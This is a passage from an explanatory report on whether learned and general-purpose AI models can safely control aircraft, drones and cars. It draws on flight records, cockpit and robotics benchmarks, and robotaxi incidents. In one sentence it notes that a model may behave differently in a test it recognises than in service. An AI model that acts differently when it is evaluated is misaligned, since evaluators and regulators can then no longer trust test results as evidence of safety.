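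The system's language processing is learned, but its steering could be largely conventional. The pilot's approval also protected the aircraft from the mistakes that speech recognition is most likely to make, because he could have refused the turn if the model had misheard "turn left" as "turn right". Merlin says it has completed hundreds of test flights, and its chief executive, Matthew George, describes the aim as "putting AI alongside human pilots". The president of the Air Line Pilots Association, Jason Ambrosi, told CNN that technology would never be a substitute for the pilots on an aircraft.

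Joby Aviation, a Californian company best known for its electric air taxi, has gone further towards removing the pilot from the aircraft. *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (Joby Aviation, 2026) reports that the company's converted Caravan flew 3,199 miles from California to North Carolina in September, in several stages. It taxied, took off, navigated and landed automatically, and it rerouted around thunderstorms. A safety pilot was aboard but made no control inputs. Supervisors watched remotely from California and an air base in South Carolina.

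The remote pilot is the pilot in command, who supervises the flight, updates the flight plan and talks to air traffic control, according to Joby Aviation's *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (2026). The pilot, rather than the software, may therefore have decided on a detour around a storm. This division of labour is closer to that of a robotaxi whose remote agent chooses the route and handles all communication than to that of a robotaxi that drives by itself.

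Joby bought the technology from Xwing in 2024. FLYING's *Joby Acquires Autonomous Flight Developer Xwing* reports that machine learning helps with vision processing, avoiding other aircraft, decision making and route planning. These are perception and planning tasks, so the flights may be only weak evidence about learned systems that move the controls directly. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) proposes a framework for certifying learned components. Durand and Dubois worked at Xwing when they wrote it.

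Joby says the Caravan has made more than 400 flights and flown 800 hours under automation. That total includes a military exercise around Hawaii in 2025, in which the aircraft flew 43.7 hours and 7,342 miles, according to AIN (2025). The remote operators were in Guam, nearly 4,000 miles away. A safety pilot was aboard every flight but never had to intervene, according to AFRL's *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise*.

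At the average speed of that exercise, the US crossing took about 19 hours. Together, the two trips lasted about 63 hours, and no safety pilot needed to take the controls. By the 3/n rule, we can be 95 percent confident that the system needs a pilot to take over no more than about once every 21 hours. A system that needed this once every 50 hours would have had a better than one in four chance of completing both trips without help, yet it would be far too unsafe to fly without a pilot.

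### A cargo aircraft with nobody aboard

In late August 2026, Elroy Air spent a week flying its Chaparral, a hybrid-electric aircraft that takes off vertically, with nobody aboard at Houma-Terrebonne Airport in Louisiana. The aircraft carried medical supplies, spare parts, food and water, and passed over houses while air traffic control managed it alongside other traffic, according to *A pilotless cargo aircraft flew over Louisiana* (Popa, 2026).

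These flights had no safety pilot to correct mistakes, so they could have provided clearer evidence than Joby's, as rider-only miles do for cars. But AIN's *Elroy Air Flies First Uncrewed Logistics Demonstrations under eIPP* (2026) reports that the company declined to disclose the number of flights, their distances, or whether the aircraft flew beyond the operators' sight. The only distance AIN gives is 2.6 miles, for an earlier demonstration in December 2025 that delivered lunch to Elroy's staff.

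It is also unclear how much of the flying was automated. Elroy calls the flights "autonomous", while FAA (2026) calls the aircraft "remotely piloted" and "highly automated". Its announcement does not mention machine learning. The flights were part of a federal programme that lets companies fly useful missions before their aircraft are certified, so an aircraft can take part without having been found safe enough for regular service. AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) reports that no electric vertical-takeoff aircraft had received FAA type certification by December 2026.

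### Emergency autoland

Garmin's Autoland, a hand-designed system, is the automation that has come closest to replacing a pilot in a real emergency. It is meant for small aircraft whose pilot has become incapacitated, and the FAA first approved it in 2020. A passenger can turn it on with a button, or it can turn itself on if the pilot stops responding. It chooses a nearby airport based on distance, weather, fuel and runway length, flies there, announces its plans by radio, lands using satellite positioning, and stops the engine on the runway.

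In December 2025, Autoland landed a twin-engine King Air near Denver, the first time it had handled a real emergency from start to finish. The system switched itself on after the aircraft lost cabin pressure. The operator said the two pilots aboard put on oxygen masks and chose to leave the system in control. They could have taken over, so even this landing had human backup.

Autoland relies on stored maps of terrain and runways, weather reports and satellite signals, so it doesn't need to interpret the world as a learned controller might. It leaves air traffic controllers to move other traffic out of the way. Like older autoland systems, it is easier to check than a learned controller but less flexible. It can land only at a suitable airport and cannot look for a field to land in if the aircraft can't reach a runway.

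### What can delivery drones show?

Delivery drones have the closest thing to a large record of uncrewed flight. Zipline, an American company that began delivering blood in Rwanda in 2016, passed 100 million miles of commercial flight in 2025 and says its drones have not seriously injured anyone. At about 60 mph, that distance took roughly 1.7 million flight hours, more than three times the 525,000 hours enough to match the general aviation baseline. The drones follow planned routes and navigate largely by conventional methods, although machine learning helps them detect other aircraft by sound.

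Zipline's drones have flown 1.7 million hours without a death, so the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 1.8 fatal accidents per million hours. That is a third of the general aviation rate, but most people who die in general aviation accidents are aboard the aircraft, and Zipline's drones carry nobody. If a drone crashed once every 10,000 hours and one crash in 1,000 killed somebody on the ground, a fleet with Zipline's hours would have about 170 crashes and an 84 percent chance of no deaths. An aircraft with passengers that crashed that often, usually fatally, would be about 17 times as dangerous as general aviation.

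Zipline's original drone weighs about 20 kilograms and carries a parachute to bring it down if something fails. A loaded Caravan weighs about four tonnes and flies nearly three times as fast, so it would hit the ground with more than 1,000 times the energy. An operator of small drones can also sacrifice the aircraft when in doubt, which is not an option with people on board.

Two pairs of Amazon drone accidents look like common-cause failures, in which one fault or condition disables several vehicles. In December 2024, two drones crashed within minutes of each other during tests in Oregon. Light rain had disturbed their laser height readings, and the software wrongly registered a landing and cut power to the propellers in mid-air. In October 2025, two more drones hit the same crane in Arizona, again within minutes of each other. A second human pilot might also have failed to see the crane,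 but would not have shared every weakness of the first.

### Is the sky easier than a street?

In cruise, an aircraft has fewer things to avoid than a car. Radar controllers usually keep aircraft at least three nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, while a robotaxi may pass a cyclist at arm's length. Other pilots hold licences, follow published routes and obey instructions, and many aircraft continually broadcast their position. A learned controller therefore needs less skill at predicting what others will do than it would in a car, and it often has minutes rather than a second to resolve a conflict.

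These advantages shrink near the ground and away from controlled airspace. Small aircraft may have no radio or transponder, and birds have neither. Delivery drones and helicopters fly among wires, trees and cranes. Airports also have ground vehicles and taxiing aircraft, and a driver can enter a runway without permission.

When something goes wrong, aircraft are harder to control safely than road vehicles, mainly because they cannot stop. A robotaxi that loses a sensor can often pull over and wait for help. An aircraft has to keep flying with whatever still works until it reaches somewhere to land. If its only engine fails at 5,000 feet, it typically has five to ten minutes before it reaches the ground, and it may come down in a crowded area. In January 2009, geese disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 shortly after it left New York. The crew landed in the Hudson River about three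 and a half minutes later, and all 155 people aboard survived.

Weather can also change how the aircraft behaves. Ice on a wing reduces lift and adds weight, so a controller trained only on clean wings may respond incorrectly. A thunderstorm can close the destination airport, and each detour uses fuel. Problems may also occur together, as when an electrical failure disables instruments while the aircraft is in cloud.

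Conventional autopilots already handle most routine cruising, so a learned controller is most useful in the situations they can't handle, which rarely occur in demonstrations. Joby's Caravan dealt with thunderstorms and a busy, unfamiliar airport while crossing the country, which is more demanding than repeating one route. But even many normal landings don't show whether an aircraft can make a forced landing.

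### Flight hours available and flight hours needed

| Aircraft | Learned functions disclosed | Human backup | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, to September 2023 | Combat manoeuvres | Two pilots aboard | 21 flights, about 30 hours |
| Delft racing drone, most reliable version | Finding gates, controlling motors | Nobody aboard | 43 flights, under 20 minutes |
| Merlin's Caravan | Understanding radio instructions | Pilot aboard | Hundreds of flights |
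| Joby's Caravan | Vision, avoiding aircraft, decisions, routes | Remote pilot, often with a pilot aboard | Over 400 flights, 800 hours |
| Elroy's Chaparral | None | Remote | Undisclosed |
| Zipline's drones | Detecting aircraft by sound | Remote | Over 100 million miles, about 1.7 million hours |

Joby has the longest published record of the larger aircraft, but it would need about 650 times as many hours to show from its flight record alone that its system is as safe as the average general aviation pilot. It would need 50,000 times as many to show that the system is as safe as airline crews. The average general aviation pilot would have a 99.5 percent chance of flying 800 hours without a fatal accident, and a system 100 times as dangerous would still have a 63 percent chance. These figures assume that nobody could step in to prevent an accident, but Joby's aircraft has often had a safety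 pilot aboard. A Caravan carrying freight would normally have a professional pilot, so the average general aviation pilot is probably too easy a standard.

A fleet of 100 Caravans, each flying 1,000 hours a year, would take just over five years to fly the 525,000 hours needed for the general aviation baseline. A freight company could do this, though slowly, if the aircraft flew without safety pilots and their software stayed much the same. The same fleet would take 400 years to fly the hours needed for the airline baseline.

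Human pilots qualify with far less experience, usually 250 flight hours for a commercial licence in the United States and normally 1,500 for an airline pilot. Regulators can accept so few hours because new pilots resemble many earlier ones, whose accident rates they know. They can also rely on examiners to draw on what they know about people. For example, someone who handles a simulated engine failure sensibly will probably understand a slightly different one. Nobody yet has comparable grounds for assuming this of a learned controller.

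## Can general-purpose models control vehicles and aircraft today?

General-purpose models can't yet control a car or an aircraft on their own nearly as reliably as a human operator. In a test of cockpit emergencies, the best model handled 73 percent completely and safely. In November 2026, OpenAI's newest model succeeded in 61 percent of attempts with a simulated humanoid robot and 41 percent with a real two-armed robot. Models also tend to take seconds to respond, while a vehicle may need a correction much sooner. However, their scores have risen quickly in 2026, and they do better when they direct a fast, specially trained controller than when they control every movement themselves.

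### Cockpit emergencies

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu et al., 2026) tested 12 models on 73 emergencies in a simulated cockpit, including engine failures, electrical fires and landing gear that will not extend. The correct responses come from the handbooks of two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44. The model reads instruments and sets switches and levers through software commands, while an imaginary captain flies the aircraft and chooses where to land. The test therefore covers a copilot's work on the aircraft's systems but not steering. The simulated cockpit changes only when the model acts, so a slow response does not make the emergency worse.

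To succeed, a model had to achieve every goal of the procedure and never break a safety rule. Breaking a rule counted as a failure even if the model later corrected the mistake. Each model made 219 attempts, three at each emergency. The table shows the four best models and the weakest.

| Model | Complete and safe | Safe but incomplete | Broke a safety rule | Emergencies handled three times out of three |
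|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 24.7% | 2.7% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 40.2% | 0.5% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 58.9% | 31.5% | 9.6% | 50.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 43.4% | 3.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 12.3% | 67.6% | 20.1% | 2.7% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished the most procedures but broke a safety rule in six attempts, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in only one. A captain might prefer a copilot that sometimes leaves a job unfinished to one that finishes more jobs but occasionally does something dangerous.

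GPT-5.6 Sol handled 53 percent of the emergencies correctly in all three attempts. If its failures had been spread at random, that figure would have been about 38 percent, so its failures were concentrated in particular emergencies. But it was also inconsistent. In 88 percent of the cases where it left out a required step, it carried out that step in another attempt at the same emergency.

Human pilots use printed checklists to avoid such omissions. Yuan and colleagues gave the models no checklist or handbook text, so a model with both might do considerably better. They did not test human pilots on the same emergencies, so the scores can't show how a model compares with a human copilot.

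### Converting benchmark failures to failures per flight hour

A benchmark measures the chance of failure per emergency, whereas accident records give a rate per flight hour. Comparing the two requires assuming how often emergencies happen. If an emergency like those in AeroCopilotBench occurred every 1,000 flight hours, GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in 27.4 percent of its attempts, would fail once every 3,650 hours. If every failure were a fatal crash, its fatal accident rate would be 48 times that of US general aviation.

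However, failing to complete a procedure does not necessarily cause a crash. In 54 of its 60 failures, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved all the critical goals, such as restarting a stopped engine, but missed some other requirement. An aircraft can usually land safely with one switch in the wrong position, especially if a captain is still flying it.

Safety violations are a better guide to danger. At the same frequency of emergencies, GPT-5.6 Sol would commit one every 36,500 hours. Many would be survivable, such as opening a cabin vent too soon after a fire. If one in five were fatal, mishandled emergencies alone would cause a fatal accident every 182,500 hours, about the same as the general aviation rate from all causes, which is one every 175,000 hours. If only one in 100 were fatal, the rate would still be more than three times that of airline crews.

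The result therefore depends mostly on how often emergencies happen and how often a violation is fatal, neither of which the benchmark measures. The violation rate is also uncertain, because with only six violations the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 6 percent, and a model may behave differently in service than in a test it recognises.

### Predicting and steering flight

A pilot has to anticipate where the aircraft will be in a few seconds. *PilotBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 41 language models could predict an aircraft's next position and attitude, using data from 708 segments of real flights in two types of light aircraft. In a closer comparison of a few models, the language models had average errors of 11 to 14 on the benchmark's combined scale, compared with 7 for the best specialised forecasting program. The gap was widest in climb and approach,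 when height, speed and the aircraft's configuration change together. The benchmark measures prediction rather than control, and it is weak evidence about the newest models because most of those named in the results date from 2024 and 2025.

Drones provide more direct evidence. Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents*, tested 22 models on simulated missions such as reading a car's licence plate or dropping a package beside a tent. None of the models had extra training for drones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the most missions of any model, 34.8 percent, while people completed 84.4 percent. Its drone collided with something on 4.3 percent of steps. Gemini Robotics 1.6, a Google model for robots, completed 32.2 percent of missions but had collisions on only 0.1 percent of steps.

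*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also reports flights with real drones. At each step the model received a camera image and chose whether to fly towards a point in it, turn, pause to reason, or signal that it had arrived. Hand-written software turned the choice into movement. The researchers compared large general-purpose models with a much smaller one that they had trained further on artificial drone data.

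| Model | Time per decision in simulation | Real flights to stationary targets | Real flights to moving targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.5 seconds | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9 seconds | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Small model with drone training | 0.6 seconds | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The small model had the best total, but it beat Gemini by only two flights out of 20, which could easily be luck. The results for moving targets are more informative. Gemini was better than the small model at finding stationary objects, but it lost every moving one, partly because the video and command links added further delay to each step. One of the moving targets was a toy plane pulled across the floor, which is much easier to follow than traffic.

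A model can avoid this delay by writing a program in advance and letting the program fly. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* describes a benchmark of this kind, Drone-Bench, in which a small drone must find and follow a particular person in an office. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, divided the job into five sub-tasks:

- build a 3D model of the office from videos and turn it into a map of obstacles
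- work out where the drone is on the map
- fly from room to room
- recognise the person in the drone's video
- follow the person as they move

A model passes a sub-task if its program does at least as well as one that Andon's staff wrote with the help of coding AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best of the 15 models, passing four of the five sub-tasks in its best runs but only three on average. The leading models' average results reached a given level about six months after their best results did. On the real drone, Fable 5's program followed a person more closely than Andon's did, but its map of the office was poor, and it flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

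In an online discussion of the benchmark, *should we be worried about how good ai is getting at coding*, the developers say the models write programs instead of choosing each movement because step-by-step control was "way too slow to follow anyone" and models were "really bad at this". Writing a program solves the speed problem, but the model then no longer controls the drone during the flight. If something happens that the program does not cover, the model's broad knowledge is of no use unless the program can stop and query the model. Drone-Bench therefore measures how well a model can write a flight controller more than how well it can fly a drone itself. It also covers only slow flight in a single office.

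### The speed gap

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic, connected 12 general-purpose models to a range of robots, most of them simulated. Controlling a legged robot's joints in real time requires roughly 83 decisions a second. Without extended reasoning, the models made one decision every 2.5 to 5 seconds, about 200 to 400 times too slow. The researchers therefore paused the simulation while each model decided. Even then, no model could get a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor, so faster computers alone would not have solved the problem.

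A car needs less frequent decisions than a legged robot because it doesn't fall over if nobody corrects it for a tenth of a second. But the delays that Berman and colleagues recorded would also be too long for a car. With one or two images, a model without extended reasoning usually took 5 to 15 seconds to respond, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 70 to 210 metres. Some models at high reasoning settings typically took 15 to 60 seconds. The four large commercial models in Park and colleagues' later drone tests took 1.4 to 3.5 seconds, which is still long enough for the car to travel 20 to 50 metres and for a child to run into the road.

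The delay matters much less if the model only makes decisions that can wait. An autopilot can hold an aircraft's altitude and heading in cruise while the model takes 15 seconds to choose a new altitude. The same delay would be disastrous if the model were moving the control surfaces during a landing in gusty wind.

### Why models do better as supervisors

The same study had models control a simulated robot arm in simple kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. When the models chose each movement of the gripper, the best, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5 percent of the tasks. The researchers then added MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model trained on this sort of movement. MolmoAct proposed each movement, which the general-purpose model could accept, change or replace. Every general-purpose model then succeeded far more often.

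This arrangement suited the strengths of both systems. MolmoAct had already learned from examples how to reach and grip. The general-purpose model had to judge whether the robot was doing the right thing, which is closer to what it had learned from text and images.

However, on familiar tasks MolmoAct did better alone than with any of the general-purpose models supervising it, because the supervisors often replaced good movements with bad ones. Mythos Preview supervised worse on these tasks than two older Claude models because it overrode MolmoAct too often.

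Supervising a reliable controller is difficult because almost all the decisions a supervisor could override are good ones. Suppose a controller makes one bad decision in 10,000, and a supervisor catches half of those but wrongly overrides one good decision in 1,000. Together they make about 10.5 bad decisions in 10,000 on average, more than ten times as many as the controller makes alone. To improve on the controller, this supervisor would have to wrongly override fewer than one good decision in 20,000.

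Supervision was more useful on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not complete alone. Several models completed some of these, but only Mythos Preview completed a significant share. A general-purpose supervisor therefore seems most valuable in situations outside the controller's training, provided the supervisor can detect them.

Park and colleagues found a similar advantage when models had to manage four simulated drones. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 50 percent of attempts when it flew all four itself, and in 93 percent when it gave written instructions to four copies of a faster model. All the models without drone training did better when they delegated like this. Part of the improvement came from the faster model being one of the better pilots in the study.

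Models can still navigate poorly when a good controller handles the robot's movement. Berman and colleagues let models steer a four-legged robot by sending speed and turn commands to a trained walking controller. The best model scored 54 out of 100 across 11 navigation tasks. Models often lost track of where the robot was, and telling them its compass heading helped every configuration the researchers tried. Aircraft already have instruments that supply heading and position, so this weakness might matter less in the air. In a trial with a real robot, Grok 4.1 Fast steered towards its target's reflection in a glass door until somebody stopped the robot.

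### The newest models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after Berman and colleagues had published their results. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee had the model paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, with impressive results after five tries. Systematic tests since then have also shown rapid progress.

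Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts.

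The robotics company XDOF tests models on real two-armed robots, with 16 tasks and 30 attempts at each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2 percent, up from 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model was the first in this test to tie a knot in a rope or spread out a T-shirt.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from several robot benchmarks into an index. The best system's relative capability rose more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026, compared with 2.4-fold in the year before. Language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed specifically to control robots. Playground notes that robots are still slow and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

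Specialised controllers still do better at some tasks. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated contest between four recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The four models beat specialised controllers at following instructions and understanding space, but all did worse than one specialised controller at general handling tasks such as opening doors and pouring. In one part of the evaluation, the robot averaged about 17 planning decisions in 32.5 minutes, or about one every two minutes.

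These tests do not involve cars or aircraft, and a robot that drops a plate can often try again. Even a perfect score would not show that a model was safe enough to control a vehicle. By the 3/n rule, success in all 100 attempts would show with 95 percent confidence only that the model fails less than about 3 percent of the time.

### Do driverless taxis run on general-purpose models?

Developers usually make a vision-language-action model for driving by training a general-purpose model further on recordings of driving. Given an instruction such as "turn left at the next junction", the model generates a path in much the same way as it would write a sentence. The path might specify, for example, where the car should be at each half-second for the next five seconds. Ordinary control software then steers the car along that path.

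Some of these models write a short explanation before choosing a path, such as "the van is signalling but has not slowed down, so wait". Writing it can improve the path they choose, and engineers can read the explanation after a mistake. But it may not be the real reason the model chose that path.

In 2024, Waymo researchers built EMMA, a research model of this kind, from Google's Gemini. It produced the positions of other vehicles and its own planned path as plain text. The researchers acknowledged that EMMA could use only a few camera frames at a time, did not use laser scanners or radar, and required a lot of computing power. In 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia presented Alpamayo-R1, which could reason in words and produce a path in about a tenth of a second on a test car. Models built from general-purpose ones can therefore be fast enough to drive if developers make them small and specialised.

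Waymo's taxis use a general-purpose model less directly. In December 2025 the company described a driving system in which a fast component combines data from cameras, laser scanners and radar, and a second component interprets unusual scenes. Waymo trained the second component using Gemini, then adapted it with its own driving data. In Waymo's example, this component can signal that the car should take another route when a vehicle is on fire, even if there is enough room to drive past. Waymo trains smaller models to imitate this large system, runs them in the car, and checks their planned paths with a separate safety layer.

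The taxis therefore benefit from some of Gemini's knowledge, but Gemini does not drive them. Their low injury rate is only weak evidence about general-purpose models, because Waymo's crash data don't separate the effect of the Gemini-based component from the effects of the laser scanners, the driving data or the safety layer. Some of the miles in Waymo's record may also predate the component.

Other companies' cars do not fill this gap. Tesla's driving network is also a specialised system, because the company trains it on video from its customers' cars. The Chinese carmakers Li Auto and XPeng have developed vision-language-action models for driver assistance, but a person has to supervise these systems, so their records reflect both the model and the driver.

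### Can broad knowledge make up for these weaknesses?

The best argument for using general-purpose models in vehicles is that driving data can never include every situation. A driver may meet a loose horse with its rider running after it, or a crowd running away from something out of sight. Each kind of event is rare, but there are many kinds. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds, and each occurs once every 100 million miles. A driver would meet one of them every 10,000 miles on average, but Waymo's 271.3 million miles would contain only two or three examples of each kind. A general-purpose model may have learned about all of them from text, photographs and video.

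Some of the experiments support this argument. Mythos Preview solved new robot tasks that the specialised controller failed at, and Navaratnarajah and colleagues found that larger models tended to do better at drone missions even though none had been trained for them. The argument also matches Waymo's reason for adding a Gemini-based component.

But general knowledge can be wrong for a particular machine. Yuan and colleagues studied the written reasoning of four models that had failed cockpit emergencies, and found that several models made the same mistakes for the same reasons. During an electrical fire in the Cessna, all four sometimes opened the cabin vents to clear the smoke while the fire warning was still on, although the handbook says to make sure the fire is out first. When an engine caught fire in the Piper, three models tried to starve the fire of oxygen by closing the cowl flap,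 which lets cooling air flow through the engine compartment, but the handbook says to open it.

These mistakes persisted in stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 40 percent of attempts on the groups of emergencies where models had failed for shared reasons, compared with 80 percent on a comparison set that the weakest models had found equally hard. If models from different companies share a misconception, they can fail together, a common-cause failure that voting among them would not prevent. Voting could catch more of the random omissions, but it might take longer.

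Knowing aviation facts is also not enough. Six of the models answered 74 to 89 percent of the questions correctly on a multiple-choice aviation test. Two of them scored about the same, but one handled less than half as many emergencies as the other.

Models sometimes invent facts as well. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate on its knowledge test fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the rate measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of saying it doesn't know. The 51 percent therefore doesn't mean that half of Astra's answers are false. Still, guessing like this is dangerous for a pilot. If a model doesn't have the length of a runway, it should look it up, and access to a reliable database would make many guesses unnecessary. But a database can't help with judgments such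 as whether people at the roadside are about to run across.

Unusual situations can also degrade a model's camera images. In the contest that 新智元 describes, all four models did worse when the organisers added noise to the camera images or partly blocked the lens. Smoke, heavy rain and glare could therefore impair a model in the situations where its broad knowledge would be most useful.

For now, general-purpose models are most promising for rare decisions that can wait several seconds, such as whether to turn back from a flooded road or which airport to divert to. A fast specialised controller would keep driving or flying while the model decides. In a robotaxi, the model would do a similar job to the remote agents who answer questions from Waymo's cars, and could make the same kind of mistake as the agent who misjudged the school bus in Austin. The car could limit the damage by accepting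 only cautious instructions from the model, such as to slow down or take another route. This would help less in an aircraft because it cannot stop in flight.

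## Why is a learned controller so hard to validate?

Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the company told regulators that every car had the repaired software. Engineers can't predict what a learned controller will do by reading it, so they have to rely on tests. Good test results may not carry over to a new situation, a new software version or a larger fleet. Human drivers share several of these weaknesses, but licensing works for them partly because learners see the world much as their examiners do, and partly because one person's bad habit affects only one car.

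### Requirements that nobody can write in full

Developers of conventional aircraft software start from written requirements, for example that a warning must sound below a certain height if the landing gear is up. They trace each requirement to the code that implements it and each piece of code back to a requirement. For the most critical software, they also run tests that exercise every decision in the code.

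These checks reveal little about a neural network that recognises pedestrians. Its code is mostly multiplication and addition, so processing a single photograph can run nearly every line, and none of its internal numbers corresponds to a requirement. The requirement is also incomplete, because a full definition of a pedestrian would have to include a child in a dinosaur costume and a man in a wheelchair under an umbrella, but exclude a life-size photograph of a person on the side of a bus. Developers instead use labelled examples as the specification, which therefore contains any errors and gaps in those examples.

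A numerical target does not solve the problem, because two networks with the same score can differ in how dangerous their errors are. Suppose both find pedestrians in 99.9 percent of test images. One might miss each person in one image out of 1,000, which hardly matters because the next image arrives a fraction of a second later. The other might miss one person in 1,000 in every image, and the car may then hit that person.

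In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was looking at her phone. Federal investigators found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at various times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions whenever the label changed, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Testing whether the sensors could detect a person at that distance would not have revealed this omission.

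Traffic rules also depend on context. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that a stop sign on a school bus or in a crossing guard's hand means something quite different from one on a signpost. He says he would expect an end-to-end system to struggle with rare rules like these.

Licensing authorities don't define a pedestrian for human drivers either. An examiner checks the applicant's eyesight and watches a short drive, because anyone old enough to apply has spent years among people and can recognize them even in odd clothes. Human perception also has faults, such as overlooking motorcycles at junctions, but researchers know about many of them from decades of accidents. A neural network may have faults that no examiner would think to look for.

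### Rare situations

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights across the city. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several driverless cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

According to *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025), Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and had its cars pull over.

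Each dark signal was a familiar problem, and a test of one car at one junction would probably have gone well. The outage differed in how many requests the cars sent. Suppose remote agents can answer 60 requests a minute and usually receive 20. If an outage raises that to 90, the queue grows by 30 a minute, and after an hour a car that joins it waits half an hour. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations early in its deployment and that they worked in smaller outages. Its fleet had since outgrown them. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross more decisively.

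The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023 involved a much rarer combination of events. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. The robotaxi then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) explains that this manoeuvre was meant to improve safety, but the car had not detected that she was underneath it.

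Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, because a stopped car can cause another crash. If only one collision in 1,000 leaves a person under the car, a controller that always pulls over will pass nearly every test based on ordinary collisions. Companies also have to recognise such an event before they can learn from it. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* reports that Cruise's remote assistants seem to have known almost immediately that the car had dragged someone, but its crisis team did not work this out until early the next morning. Cruise did not volunteer the dragging to regulators, and California suspended its driverless permits about three weeks after the crash.

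A system can also recognise an unusual hazard and still make the wrong decision. In April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road. Hawkins (2026), in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles*, reports that the software identified the water as possibly too deep, but the car slowed down and still drove in. NHTSA's notice of the resulting recall describes the same behaviour on faster roads. Because Waymo could not yet rely on the controller, it reduced the operational design domain while it worked on a permanent repair, tightening the weather limits on its service and changing its maps.

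Engineers can estimate how often a fleet will meet a new kind of event. I. J. Good, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, showed that the chance of the next event being a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of events so far. If a fleet has logged 100,000 unusual events, and 2,000 kinds appear only once, then about 2 percent of future unusual events will be new. A fleet that has 1,000 unusual events a day would meet about 20 new kinds daily. However, the estimate depends on how finely engineers divide events into kinds, and it can't show which new events would be dangerous. It also assumes that conditions stay the same, so it wouldn't hold if the fleet moved to a city with snow.

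People also handle rare situations badly. More than half of US flood drownings happen when someone drives into the water, according to the National Weather Service. US drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers, partly because they have met fewer hazards. Many states therefore restrict new drivers from driving at night or with several passengers, much as an operational design domain limits where and when an automated vehicle may drive. Airline pilots regularly practise engine failures and other emergencies in simulators. Practice works well for people because they generalise from a few examples. For instance, a driver who knows they have just hit a pedestrian does not need special training to check where the person is before moving the car.

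### How small errors grow

In closed loop, where a controller's actions affect the situations it faces next, the expected number of bad actions can grow with the square of the length of a drive. Suppose a controller learns by imitating recordings of good driving and, in situations like those in the recordings, makes a mistake with probability ε at each of a drive's T steps. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the car into a situation unlike any in the recordings, and every later action is wrong too. There are T steps at which this can begin, and each can lead to as many as T bad actions, so the expected number can grow in proportion to εT².

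The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε. If it comes at step 1, all T steps go wrong. If it comes at step 2, T − 1 steps go wrong, and so on. The expected number of bad steps is therefore at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

or about half of εT². This formula gives the 18 bad actions in the earlier example of a one-minute drive. For a two-minute drive it gives about 70, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the errors.

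Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a general version of this result in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Their limit is εT², about twice as high, because they treat ε as an average over the whole drive, which allows for most of the mistakes to come at the start, when each one spoils the most steps.

In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy called DAgger, which collects examples of recovery:

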